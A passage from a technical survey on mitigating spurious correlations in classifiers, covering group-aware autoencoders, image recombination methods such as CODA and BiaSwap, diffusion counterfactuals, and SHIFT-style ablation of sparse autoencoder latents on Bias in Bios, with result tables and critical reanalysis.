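When trained only to minimize prediction error, the model gives each factor's own measurement a weight of 0.81 and the other factor's measurement a weight of 0.14. The other factor's measurement helps cancel noise while the factors are correlated, but makes the estimates worse once they no longer are. To make the two estimates independent, the model has to subtract 0.46 times the other measurement, which distorts both estimates on training and test data. When the estimates only have to be conditionally independent, the model ignores the other measurement and performs equally well on both datasets.

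Resampling also keeps the penalty from working against the label loss. If we copy images from the smaller groups until all four groups are the same size, half of the birds on each background are waterbirds and the correlation is zero. A code can then identify every bird and still be independent of the background.

The copies add no new birds, however. Each of the 56 waterbirds on land appears about 62 times in the resampled set, and an encoder can memorise these few photographs instead of learning what waterbirds look like away from water. If a group is missing altogether, there is nothing to copy, and requiring conditional independence fails too. For example, when all landbirds are on land, comparing landbirds with each other can't show whether the bird part of the code also records land.

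### A linear group-aware autoencoder

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, combine attribute labels, an independence penalty and resampling. They leave a pretrained image network unchanged and apply a linear autoencoder to its features, on the assumption that the network mixes bird and background linearly and that a linear map can undo the mixing. The procedure has five steps:

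1. Compute the feature vector $h$ of every Waterbirds image with the pretrained network.
2. Resample the training images so that all four groups have equal weight.
3. Train a linear encoder that splits $h$ into a label part $z_y$, a background part $z_a$ and a remainder $z_n$, together with a linear decoder that reconstructs $h$ from all three.
4. Keep $z_y$ and discard the other two parts.
5. Fit a linear classifier to $z_y$.

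The autoencoder's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\ell(\hat y,y)+\ell(\hat a,a)+10\,\lVert\hat h-h\rVert+50\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z_y,z_a),$$

where $\hat y$ is a linear prediction of the label from $z_y$ and $\hat a$ a linear prediction of the background from $z_a$. The remainder $z_n$ gives the decoder a place for everything else, such as the bird's pose, so that the reconstruction term doesn't force it into the other two parts.

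The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares pairs of images. For a batch of $n$ images, let $K_{ij}$ be the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ according to $z_y$, and $L_{ij}$ their similarity according to $z_a$. After centring both tables, so that every row and column averages zero, one computes

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}.$$

HSIC is large if images whose codes have similar bird parts also tend to have similar background parts. With a suitable measure of similarity and unlimited data, it is zero only if the two parts are independent. Even a perfect code would have a high HSIC on the original training set, because two waterbirds usually both appear on water. Resampling removes this pattern.

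Darbinyan and colleagues tested features from ResNet-50, the stronger convolutional network RegNetY, and DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. They describe resampling only for the autoencoder, so they seem to have trained the classifiers on the raw features and on the label part with the ordinary, biased training set. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Features | Raw features | Label part $z_y$ | 20 principal components of $z_y$ | "Upper bound" |
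|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2 | 78.7 | 81.7 | 82.9 |
| RegNetY | 83.5 | 87.4 | 90.4 | 94.1 |
| DINOv2 | 88.5 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 94.6 |

The principal components of a code are the directions along which it varies most. Darbinyan and colleagues reason that the encoder has to shrink the directions that carry the background, so most of the variation left in $z_y$ should concern the bird. They therefore expect that dropping the directions with less variation will remove more of the background. The same step fails on the raw ResNet-50 features, whose most variable directions include the background. Keeping only 20 components of those features lowers worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 51.3%.

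The "upper bound" is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on raw features from test images, in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. Darbinyan and colleagues used cross-validation, so they never scored the classifier on images it was trained on. The bound is a useful reference point but not a mathematical limit. For ResNet-50, it varied by 3.9 points between folds, and its average of 92.3% was below the 93.9% average accuracy of the 20-component code. They also note that other ways of fitting a linear classifier can give higher worst-group accuracy.

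Some of the smaller differences may come from the fitting procedure. For RegNetY, rotating $z_y$ onto its principal components while keeping all of them raised worst-group accuracy from 87.4% to 89.7%, although a rotation doesn't change which linear classifiers are possible. Keeping only 20 components then added just 0.7 points. On ResNet-50, a classifier that used all three parts of the code scored about six points higher than one on the raw features, though the two should have scored nearly the same. Darbinyan and colleagues suspect that the encoder happened to lose some spurious information. If so, part of the 18.5-point gain on ResNet-50 may not come from the separation.

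A simpler method uses no autoencoder but requires a mask of the bird in every training image. It scores each of the network's output neurons by how much the neuron depends on pixels of the bird rather than the background, and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. This raised worst-group accuracy to 67.7% for ResNet-50 with 100 neurons and to 88.0% for RegNetY with 350, the latter about as good as RegNetY's label part. In both networks, some neurons respond mainly to the bird and others mainly to the background. When Darbinyan and colleagues rotated the features at random before scoring them, the advantage shrank or disappeared.

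Neuron selection failed on DINOv2. The best 100 neurons gave 79.8%, well below the 88.5% from all 768, and keeping 700 gave 88.6%. The autoencoder still reached 93.5%. DINOv2 evidently represents bird and background along different directions, which a learned linear map can separate. Deleting neurons cannot separate them because individual neurons mix the two.

### What the decoder adds once group labels are available

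A linear classifier on $z_y$ is also a linear classifier on the raw features. If the encoder computes $z_y=Wh$ and the classifier gives the code the weights $v$, the score is

$$v^\top z_y=(W^\top v)^\top h.$$

The linear autoencoder therefore doesn't make any new classifiers available, and can only steer training towards a better one. Fitting the linear classifier to the raw features of the resampled images, using group labels to resample, can do the same without an autoencoder, as last-layer retraining does with a small balanced set. Darbinyan and colleagues do not compare their method with this, so their gain over the raw features combines the effect of the autoencoder with the effect of using group labels.

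The autoencoder might still help because it reduces the features to a code with 20 dimensions. A linear classifier trained on all 2,048 ResNet-50 features may be able to fit the 56 waterbirds on land through accidental details of those photographs. Once it fits them, their resampled copies add almost nothing to the loss, so resampling has little effect. A classifier with only 20 dimensions is much less able to fit them this way. The poor result with 20 components of the raw features shows that reducing the dimensions is not sufficient, so the labels that shape the code must matter too.

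It remains unclear whether the reconstruction term contributes anything. The final classifier uses neither the decoder nor $z_n$, and Funke and colleagues separate factors using losses without reconstruction. A direct test would be to retrain the encoder of Darbinyan and colleagues without the reconstruction term, keeping the label losses, the HSIC penalty and the resampling.

In a related experiment, Jaiswal and colleagues compared a plain classifier, a version with the decoder but without the adversaries, and the full method on handwritten digits. They rotated the digits by up to 45° in training and by larger angles in testing.

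| | Plain classifier | With decoder | With decoder and adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit accuracy at ±55° | 82.6 | 82.9 | 85.6 |
| Digit accuracy at ±65° | 67.4 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| Accuracy at recovering the training angle from the code | 58.6 | 40.9 | 33.8 |

The decoder alone removed much of the information about the angle but improved digit accuracy by less than a point. Most of the improvement came from adding the adversaries, but they could not have worked without the decoder, because in this method only reconstruction gives $e_2$ any content. With attribute labels, the attribute loss supplies that content, so a decoder is less necessary. The angle was unrelated to the digit in these data, which makes the test easier than one with a spurious correlation.

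*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SupER, which uses neither attribute labels nor group labels in training but can outperform methods that use group labels. SupER splits the code of a β-VAE into two parts and trains a label classifier on each. The image-text model CLIP provides a heatmap of the pixels that correspond to the word "bird". An extra loss makes one classifier rely on those pixels and the other on the rest of the image, and SupER keeps only the first classifier.

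On the usual Waterbirds training set, SupER's worst-group accuracy was 84.4%, against 89.3% for reweighting with group labels and 89.7% for last-layer retraining. Without the minority groups in training, SupER fell to 79.7%, reweighting to 56.4%, and last-layer retraining to 48.2%. SupER can still use the word "bird" to identify the relevant part of the image when whole groups are missing. The same type of network trained and tested only on the bird region of each image scored 83.0%, so SupER's 79.7% is close to the accuracy one could expect from a classifier that never sees the background.

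It is less clear how much of this is due to the autoencoder, since CLIP's heatmaps could also guide an ordinary classifier. On a dataset of dog photographs, Liu, Liu and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose and then fell as they increased $\beta$. This suggests that moderate pressure towards disentanglement helps. The experiment does not measure what reconstruction contributes, because changing $\beta$ alters the weight of the KL term and leaves the decoder in place.

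## Using the decoder to create or repair training images

The decoder can supply training images for an ordinary classifier, whereas the methods described so far train the final classifier on the code. This involves encoding two images, swapping the parts of their codes that hold the spurious feature, and decoding the results. If the swap worked perfectly, images of a waterbird on water and a landbird on land would yield a waterbird on land and a landbird on water.

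Resampling, by contrast, can only repeat the few existing minority images. In *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) measured how much variety matters, using images of digits in which each digit usually has its own colour. When 2,449 different minority images made up only 1% of each training batch, accuracy on randomly coloured digits was 78.0%. When 491 minority images were repeated until they filled half of each batch, accuracy was 67.2%. The 78.0% varied by six points between runs, but the result supports making new minority examples over repeating old ones.

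### How CODA recombines images

Ou and Zhang (2024), in *CODA*, use a label for the spurious attribute of every training image. They first train an autoencoder with two encoders. The variance encoder produces a code $z$ for the spurious feature, and the invariance encoder produces a code $t$ for everything else. A decoy classifier predicts the spurious attribute $a$ from $z$, and the decoder reconstructs the image from both codes. Together these networks minimise

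$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x\mid z,t)+\alpha\log p(a\mid z)\big]+\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\Vert p(z)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(t\mid x)\Vert p(t)\big),$$

with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=5$. The decoy classifier rewards storing colour in $z$, and the high $\gamma$ discourages storing anything else there. The decoder still needs the digit's shape, which therefore goes into $t$. CODA does without an adversary like FFVAE's, because such training can be unstable.

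The loss does not guarantee the intended split, because with these weights it would be lowest with the colour in $t$. Moving the colour from $z$ to $t$ would raise the decoy classifier's term by at most $0.1\times\ln 2\approx0.07$, but would lower the KL term by at least $4\times\ln 2\approx2.8$. Training evidently did not reach that solution, since a small classifier on $z$ identified the colour of every test image. Perhaps the decoy classifier causes $z$ to encode the colour early in training, and the colour stays there.

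A classifier on $t$ predicted the label with a worst-group accuracy of 71.3%, close to the 75% ceiling for shape alone. When Ou and Zhang trained it to predict colour instead, its test accuracy was 41.4%, which they regard as comparable to random guessing. But a classifier using only shape would do worse than guessing, scoring about 32.5%, because it would learn a link between shape and colour that holds in 67.5% of the training images but only 32.5% of the test images. The extra nine points could come from a trace of colour in $t$ or from mistakes in recognising the shape.

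With the autoencoder trained, Ou and Zhang build the final classifier $f$ as follows:

1. Encode every image $x_i$ in a batch as $(z_i,t_i)$.
2. For each image, pick $L$ images at random from the batch and decode $t_i$ with each of their $z$ codes. This gives synthetic versions $\hat x_1,\dots,\hat x_L$, which should keep the original label.
3. Train $f$ on the original images with cross-entropy, plus $\lambda$ times a penalty for inconsistent predictions.

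Let $p_j$ be the probability that $f$ gives to the correct label on $\hat x_j$, and let $\tilde m$ be the average prediction on the synthetic versions, weighted by $p_j^\beta$ and rescaled to sum to one. The penalty, called the reweighted consistency loss, is

$$\frac12\Big[\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^{L}(1-p_j)^\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(\hat x_j)\Vert\tilde m\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\Vert\tilde m\big)\Big].$$

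Versions that $f$ classifies correctly and confidently have the most influence on $\tilde m$. The factor $(1-p_j)^\beta$ puts more weight on disagreement from versions that $f$ misclassifies.

On CelebA, $L$ is 4 and about 42% of the training photographs show men. With ordinary sampling, the 22,880 blond women would therefore yield about 38,000 synthetic blond men in each pass through the data, compared with 1,387 real ones.

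### CODA's results and training cost

In this version of ColoredMNIST, colour agrees with the label in 85% of training images and 15% of test images. Ou and Zhang added CODA to ERM, Group DRO and group-balanced sampling, which draws equally often from every group. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups.

| Method | ColoredMNIST, worst group | ColoredMNIST, gap | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, gap |
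|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 50.9 | 24.4 | 73.1 | 20.7 |
| JTT | 71.0 | 5.2 | 76.5 | 20.9 |
| ERM | 2.1 | 92.7 | 47.8 | 51.8 |
| ERM with CODA | 71.7 | 2.5 | 83.7 | 9.9 |
| Group-balanced sampling | 71.6 | 2.7 | 83.4 | 10.8 |
| Group-balanced sampling with CODA | 72.1 | 2.4 | 86.6 | 7.3 |
| Group DRO | 71.1 | 3.3 | 88.2 | 4.9 |
| Group DRO with CODA | 72.0 | 2.4 | 89.3 | 4.0 |

CODA performs much better than ERM, but group-balanced sampling uses the same labels and does equally well without generating images. Adding CODA to Group DRO on CelebA raised worst-group accuracy by one point and lowered average accuracy from 93.0% to 90.9%. If blond men were the worst group, that gain is about two of the 180 blond men in the test set.

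CODA helped more on a version with ten digits and ten colours, which has 100 groups, some containing only 0.13% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy was 85.5% with group-balanced sampling, 82.2% with Group DRO and 91.9% with CODA added to ERM. Unlike resampling, recombination can give a rare group the digit shapes of much larger groups.

The CelebA autoencoder took about 45 hours to train on one GPU, and the classifier took another 11 to 19 hours. In the last 20 of the autoencoder's 50 training passes, Ou and Zhang trained the encoder and decoder partly against each other to sharpen the images, because VAEs tend to produce blurry ones. The finished classifier needs no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

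### Swapping features without decoding them

Lee and colleagues avoid the cost of decoding by training the classifier on the exchanged codes themselves. They use no group labels and train a decoder only to visualise the codes. Two encoders produce an intrinsic code $z_i$ and a bias code $z_b$, and each has its own linear classifier, which receives both codes. A loss that favours easy examples trains the bias branch. The intrinsic branch gives each example the weight

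$$W=\frac{\ell_b}{\ell_i+\ell_b},$$

where $\ell_b$ and $\ell_i$ are the cross-entropy losses of the bias and intrinsic classifiers. An example that the bias branch gets wrong thus receives a high weight.

After 10,000 training steps, the method also shuffles the bias codes among the images of a batch. The intrinsic classifier then has to predict the label of the image that supplied $z_i$, and the bias classifier has to predict the label of the image that supplied $z_b$.

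On the coloured digits with 1% minority images, accuracy rose from 52.1% with ordinary training to 74.0% with the two branches and 81.7% with the delayed exchange of codes. Exchanging codes from the start gave only 72.3%. Lee and colleagues attribute this lower accuracy to the features still being mixed early in training, which makes the exchanged codes act as noise.

Another experiment used photographs of faces, where the task is to tell young people from old and gender is the spurious attribute. Most young people in the training set are women and most old people are men. Accuracy on young men and old women rose from 56.9% with ordinary training to 63.9% with exchanged codes. LfF, which does not exchange codes, reached 62.2%, so most of the improvement did not require exchanging them.

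### BiaSwap translates whole images

Kim, Lee and Choo (2021), in *BiaSwap*, also work without group labels, but they decode the exchanged codes into images:

1. Train a classifier that favours whatever is easy to learn, as in LfF.
2. Score each image by $|c-p_{\max}|$, where $c$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and $p_{\max}$ is the classifier's highest class probability. Treat images with above-average scores as minority images.
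3. Train a swapping autoencoder, which splits each image into a content code and a style code. Besides a reconstruction loss, it uses one network to judge whether the output looks real and another to judge whether patches of it match the image that supplied the style.
4. Combine the content of majority images with the style of minority images, decode the results and add them to the training data.

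The original swapping autoencoder compares patches from random places in the image. BiaSwap takes most patches from the regions the biased classifier relies on, so that the style code transfers the shortcut rather than the general look of the image.

With 1% minority images, BiaSwap reached 83.7% accuracy on randomly coloured digits, compared with 48.8% for ordinary training and 70.1% for LfF. On a similar task with faces, accuracy on the minority groups rose from 51.0% to 58.9%, while LfF reached 55.6%. LfF lost much more accuracy on the majority groups, scoring 59.9% compared with 99.1% for BiaSwap.

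Choosing the patches made little difference on the digits but was essential on the faces, where random patches gave 51.2% accuracy on minority images, almost the same as without BiaSwap. When Kim and colleagues stopped separating majority from minority images before pairing them, accuracy fell to 45.0% on the faces and 43.0% on the digits, both below ordinary training. They explain that exchanging styles between two majority images only produces another majority image. That holds for two images of the same class, but a 0 with the colour of a majority 1 would be a minority example. Some of the loss may therefore come from swaps that changed something other than colour.

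On faces, BiaSwap gained about eight points with decoding, and the method of Lee and colleagues gained about seven without it. The experiments used different image sizes and shares of minority images, so they don't establish which method is better, but they show no clear accuracy benefit from decoding. Decoding does let people inspect the images and train any classifier on them, whereas a classifier trained on exchanged codes depends on the encoders that produced them.

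### Counterfactual images from diffusion autoencoders

A diffusion autoencoder uses a diffusion model as its decoder, which produces much sharper images than a VAE. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, use one to generate counterfactuals, altered versions of an image that are meant to change a classifier's prediction. Their method, DiDAE, leaves a pretrained image model unchanged and trains only the decoder. For each image, it proceeds as follows:

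1. Encode the image as a vector $h$ with the pretrained model, and compute the noise from which the decoder reproduces the image given $h$. The noise holds details that $h$ lacks, such as pose and texture.
2. Choose a direction $v_k$ that stands for one concept, and read off the image's coefficient $c_k$ along it.
3. Move the vector to $h'=h+(c_k'-c_k)v_k$, where $c_k'$ is the largest or smallest coefficient found in a validation set.
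4. Decode $h'$ with the same noise.

A teacher then examines the images that changed the classifier's prediction. The teacher adds an image to the training set with its original label if only the spurious feature changed, and discards it if the core feature changed. The last step is a round of fine-tuning on the enlarged set.

Bender and colleagues report the result as Gain, which in their examples corresponds to the share of the remaining error that the repair removes. Because the error is averaged over groups, Gain does not show the error for the worst group. The table compares DiDAE with a plain diffusion autoencoder and with SCE, which searches for each counterfactual by following gradients. The CelebA training set was altered so that gender matched hair colour in 98% of the images.

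| Source of counterfactuals | Gain on CelebA | Gain on Camelyon17 | CelebA images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion autoencoder | 5.0 ± 13.8 | 12.5 ± 22.2 | 15.6 |
| SCE | 23.4 | 22.2 | 0.02 |
| DiDAE | 35.5 ± 2.3 | 35.0 ± 10.0 | 14.3 |

SCE took so long that it ran only once on these two datasets. On an artificial dataset of squares, where SCE ran four times, it did better than DiDAE, with a Gain of 90.6 against 77.0.

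Training on generated counterfactual images also worked better than deleting the spurious direction from the representation. For a linear classifier on the pretrained features, the Gain on CelebA was 70.6 with counterfactuals and 22.6 with deletion. Bender and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model stores a concept along several redundant directions, so the classifier can still use the others after one is deleted.

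These results depend heavily on outside information. The CelebA directions came from attribute labels, and the teacher in the main experiments was a classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation. Someone who already had such a classifier would have little reason to repair another. When a person replaced the teacher and judged each direction once from a collage of examples, Gain on CelebA fell from 32.7 to 20.9 in a matched run.

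On photographs of crocodiles and lizards with misleading surroundings, the repair raised average group accuracy from 57% to 64%. This is a Gain of 16.3, compared with 5.4 for Group DRO. Bender and colleagues took the Group DRO result from an earlier paper and do not report one for CelebA, where Group DRO is a strong baseline.

### Inpainting suspect regions for object detection

Srinivasan and Seemakurthy (2024), in *Autoencoder Based Approach for the Mitigation of Spurious Correlations*, alter images when the model is used, not when it is trained. Their task is to draw boxes around wheat heads in field photographs from the Global Wheat Head Detection 2021 dataset. The detector, YOLOv5, mistakes patches of bright sunlight for wheat heads. Their correction has four steps:

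1. Mark pixels with a brightness between 170 and 255, and smooth the result into a mask.
2. Fill the masked regions from their surroundings with the Navier–Stokes method, a standard inpainting algorithm that involves no learning.
3. Pass the original photograph through an autoencoder trained to output the inpainted version. This is meant to smooth the visible seams that inpainting leaves.
4. Run the detector on the original, the inpainted image and the autoencoder's output, and merge overlapping boxes by weighted boxes fusion, which averages their positions according to the detector's confidence.

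The autoencoder therefore does not locate the sunlit regions or determine what replaces them. A separate autoencoder, built on the detector's layers, served only to explain the detector's mistakes. Its reconstructions highlighted sunlit ground as well as wheat.

The score for one image is the number of correct boxes divided by the total of correct, false and missed boxes. Srinivasan and Seemakurthy average this score within each domain of the dataset and then across domains. The table gives results at two confidence thresholds for the detector. The columns on the right add boxes from another detector, fine-tuned from ImageNet weights.

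| Images used | One detector, threshold 0.25 | One detector, threshold 0.30 | Extra detector, threshold 0.25 | Extra detector, threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.580 | 0.581 | not reported | not reported |
| Original and inpainted | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| Original and autoencoder output | 0.580 | 0.582 | 0.594 | 0.592 |
| All three | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.592 | 0.587 |

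With one detector, adding the autoencoder's output to the other two images raised the score by 0.004 to 0.006. With the extra detector, it lowered the score by 0.007 at both thresholds. Srinivasan and Seemakurthy report an improvement of about two points, based on a score of 0.599. They attribute that score to inpainting without the autoencoder in their detailed results, but to all three images combined in their summary. Without a score for both detectors on unaltered images, one can't tell how much of the improvement, if any, comes from inpainting.

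The experiment provides little evidence about classification. A sunlit patch can be removed without removing the wheat head because they occupy different parts of the image, whereas gender in a CelebA photograph is spread over the same face that shows the hair. Merging boxes also protects detections from the original image if inpainting erases a real wheat head, but a classifier has only one prediction per image to combine. The measure averages over domains and does not compare groups in which a spurious correlation holds with groups in which it fails.

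### How generated images can harm the classifier

An imperfect exchange can change the core feature along with the spurious one. If one in ten of CODA's synthetic blond men came out with dark hair, each pass would contain about 3,800 dark-haired men whom the loss treats as blond, nearly three times the number of real blond men. This kind of error occurred with the plain diffusion autoencoder, where a single edit changed hair colour, make-up and gender together. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the bias branch predicted gender correctly on only 49.0% of the test faces, no better than guessing, so its code had not isolated gender.

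The problem remains with more realistic decoders. Bender and colleagues found that, for a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars, edits meant to add or remove rail tracks often changed the whole scene. In another test, with two kinds of boat, a linear approximation of the classifier indicated that 309 edits along one direction would change the prediction. After decoding, only four both changed the prediction and moved the intended concept in the right direction. Even when an edit appears to change only the intended concept in the latent space, the decoded image therefore still has to be checked.

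Poor reconstructions can also lose details that the classifier needs. Ou and Zhang replaced CODA's ResNet-18 encoders on coloured digits with small three-layer ones, which raised the reconstruction loss on test images from 0.0006 to 0.054. The exchanged images still looked well separated, but worst-group accuracy fell from 71.7% to 67.5% with ERM and from 72.1% to 69.8% with group-balanced sampling. Group-balanced sampling without any synthetic images reached 71.6%, so adding the poorer images lowered accuracy. The harm could be greater for birds, where a beak may cover only a few pixels, but none of these image-generation studies reports results on Waterbirds. Pasting birds onto new backgrounds with a segmentation mask would keep the beak intact.

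Artefacts of generation could become a new shortcut. If all the synthetic images are slightly blurred and show minority combinations, a classifier could predict the label usually paired with the background in sharp images and the opposite label in blurred ones. It would fit the training data but still fail on real minority images. CODA is less prone to this problem because its random exchanges produce synthetic images in every group, so blur alone does not indicate whether the usual correlation holds.

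There appears to be no direct evidence that classifiers learn such a rule. The closest result comes from Kim and colleagues, who trained classifiers on images altered by a style-transfer method that changes textures unrealistically. Accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.8% on the digits and from 74.9% to 69.9% on the faces, but rose slightly on a dataset of human actions. The method also left gender unchanged, so the lower accuracy on faces need not come from artefacts. A more direct test would decode majority images without changing them and add them to the training set as well. If accuracy on real minority images then rose, the classifier had probably been using the artefacts.

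## Removing spurious features from text classifiers with sparse autoencoders

Ablating the latents of a sparse autoencoder acts directly on a trained classifier, whereas swapping a spurious feature in a decoded image requires retraining the classifier on the edited images and can damage the core feature. Ablation suits text because cues such as gender are too scattered to cut out of the input.

### Why ablate latents and not neurons

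Deleting neurons would be simpler, but a neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. If the same neuron responds to "she" and to medical terms, deleting it removes part of both the shortcut and the core feature. An SAE latent doesn't have to correspond to any one neuron, and because there are many latents, each can respond to a narrower range of concepts.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) compared SAE latents with neurons in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Crowdworkers rated the latents as significantly easier to interpret. In a grammar task where the model chooses a verb form such as "is" or "are" to fit the subject, fewer than 100 SAE components accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison somewhat favors SAEs because their components included error terms,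 each of which is a whole vector and can hold a lot of information.

These error terms also matter for the edit itself. An SAE reconstructs an activation vector $h$ only approximately, so

$$h=\sum_j u_jd_j+b+\varepsilon(h),$$

where $u_j$ is the value of latent $j$, $d_j$ its column of the decoder matrix, $b$ an offset and $\varepsilon(h)$ the part that the SAE misses. Setting the latents in a set $S$ to zero gives

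$$h'=h-\sum_{j\in S}u_jd_j.$$

Keeping $\varepsilon(h)$ ensures that the edit changes only the chosen latents, but it also preserves any trace of gender in $\varepsilon(h)$. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, $\varepsilon(h)$ made up 1–15% of the variance of the activations.

### SHIFT on biographies of professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues call their method SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They tested it on two professions from Bias in Bios. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The method has five steps:

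1. Train a linear classifier on the language model's activations, using the biased training set.
2. Estimate how much each SAE latent affects the classifier's loss, and keep the latents with large effects.
3. Have a person inspect each of these latents and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
4. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
5. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased data with those latents still ablated.

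The effect in step 2 is the change in the loss $m$ when latent $j$ is set to zero. Running the model again for every latent would take too long, so a gradient approximates the change:

$$m(x\mid u_j=0)-m(x)\;\approx\;-u_j\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial u_j}.$$

Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version, which averages the gradient over ten points between zero and the latent's actual value. They trained SAEs on several components of every layer, and 67 latents passed the threshold.

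In step 3, for each latent, they looked at the passages in a large general text collection that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the 67 latents irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. This step uses extra text but no extra labels.

The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set. Gender accuracy is the share of biographies for which the classifier's prediction matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender has a gender accuracy of about 50%.

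| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Usual pairings | Reversed pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 93.4 | 73.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

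The last two columns give profession accuracy on the usual pairings (male professors and female nurses) and on the reversed ones (female professors and male nurses). Both can be calculated from the profession and gender columns. For a usual pairing, an answer is either right about both profession and gender or wrong about both, while for a reversed pairing it is right about exactly one. Because each kind of pairing makes up half of the test set, accuracy on the usual pairings is profession accuracy plus gender accuracy minus 50, and accuracy on the reversed pairings is profession accuracy minus gender accuracy plus 50.

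The original classifier was almost perfect on the usual pairings but predicted according to gender on about three-quarters of the reversed ones. SHIFT raised accuracy on the reversed pairings by 60 points and lowered it on the usual ones by about seven. Retraining recovered some of that loss and raised accuracy on the reversed pairings further.

Retraining slightly lowered gender accuracy, from 54.0% to 52.0%, which is surprising because gender still predicted every label in the retraining data. The ablation therefore seems to have left little gender information that a linear classifier could easily use. In Chroma-VAE, by contrast, a classifier trained on the cleaned part of the code could recover a faint copy of the shortcut.

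Marks and colleagues first tried to apply SHIFT to neurons, but essentially none were interpretable, so a person could not judge which to remove. For the neuron result in the table, they instead used gender labels from the balanced set, which SHIFT did not have, to select the 55 neurons that contributed most to gender accuracy. Even with this advantage, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%.

Using the same labels to select 55 SAE latents gave a profession accuracy of 88.5% and a gender accuracy of 54.3%, almost exactly matching the results from human judgements. The worst-group accuracy reported for this variant, 62.9%, is inconsistent with those figures. They imply an average of 84.2% on the two groups with reversed pairings, so if one scored 62.9%, the other would have to score 105.5%. The same calculation shows that neither group with the usual pairings could have scored 62.9%. Profession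 and gender accuracy are therefore a safer basis for comparing the two selections.

SHIFT needs no group labels and, unlike JTT and last-layer retraining, no examples of female professors or male nurses. But it does need SAEs for the model and a person who can tell from a list of text passages what a latent represents. Its original test covered only one pair of professions and one small language model.

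### Turning SHIFT into a score

Having a person read dozens of latents is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2024) therefore used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead. The model read the passages and words associated with each latent and rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the latent related to gender and to profession. Its ratings agreed moderately with human ratings, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

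They also tried a faster variant without the language model, which trains a linear probe to predict the spurious attribute and selects the latents that contribute most to its output. A later benchmark, presented by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, uses this variant under the name spurious correlation removal. It ranks latents by the absolute value of

$$I_j=(d_j\cdot w)\,(\bar u_j^{+}-\bar u_j^{-}),$$

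where $w$ holds the weights of the gender probe, and $\bar u_j^{+}$ and $\bar u_j^{-}$ are the latent's average values on biographies of women and of men. Suppose $d_j\cdot w$ is 0.5 for two latents. If one averages 2.0 on women's biographies and 0.2 on men's, it scores 0.9. If the other responds to full stops and averages 3.0 and 2.9, it scores only 0.05, although it is more active.

The benchmark then sets the top $n$ latents to zero in the biased profession classifier and measures its accuracy on balanced data. The score is

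$$S=\frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}}-A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}}-A_{\mathrm{base}}},$$

where $A_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the accuracy before the ablation, $A_{\mathrm{abl}}$ the accuracy after it, and $A_{\mathrm{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended concept. A score of 0 means no improvement, 1 means that the ablation closed the whole gap, and a harmful ablation gives a negative score.

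The profession accuracies of Marks and colleagues can serve as an example. For SHIFT without retraining,

$$S=\frac{88.5-61.9}{93.0-61.9}=\frac{26.6}{31.1}\approx0.86.$$

Ablating the neurons scores 0.44, and SHIFT with retraining scores 1.00. The score uses average accuracy, so it can hide low accuracy on one group. With worst-group accuracies in the same formula, SHIFT scores 0.76, because its accuracy on one group was still only 76.0%.

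The fast selection gives up the main advantage of SHIFT because a gender probe needs gender labels on data where gender does not determine profession. In the biased set, the two labels are identical, so a "gender" probe trained only on that set would learn profession too. Anyone who has balanced data labelled for both attributes can train the oracle itself, which scores 1 by definition. The score therefore measures how well an SAE separates two concepts, and provides little evidence on whether ablation is the best way to repair a classifier.

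Selecting latents with labels alone seems to be a reasonable substitute for the slower procedure of also filtering them when the aim is to rank SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.81 between scores before and after a language model filtered the latents. The language model also rated most of the label-selected latents as interpretable.

### Which sparse autoencoders separate concepts best

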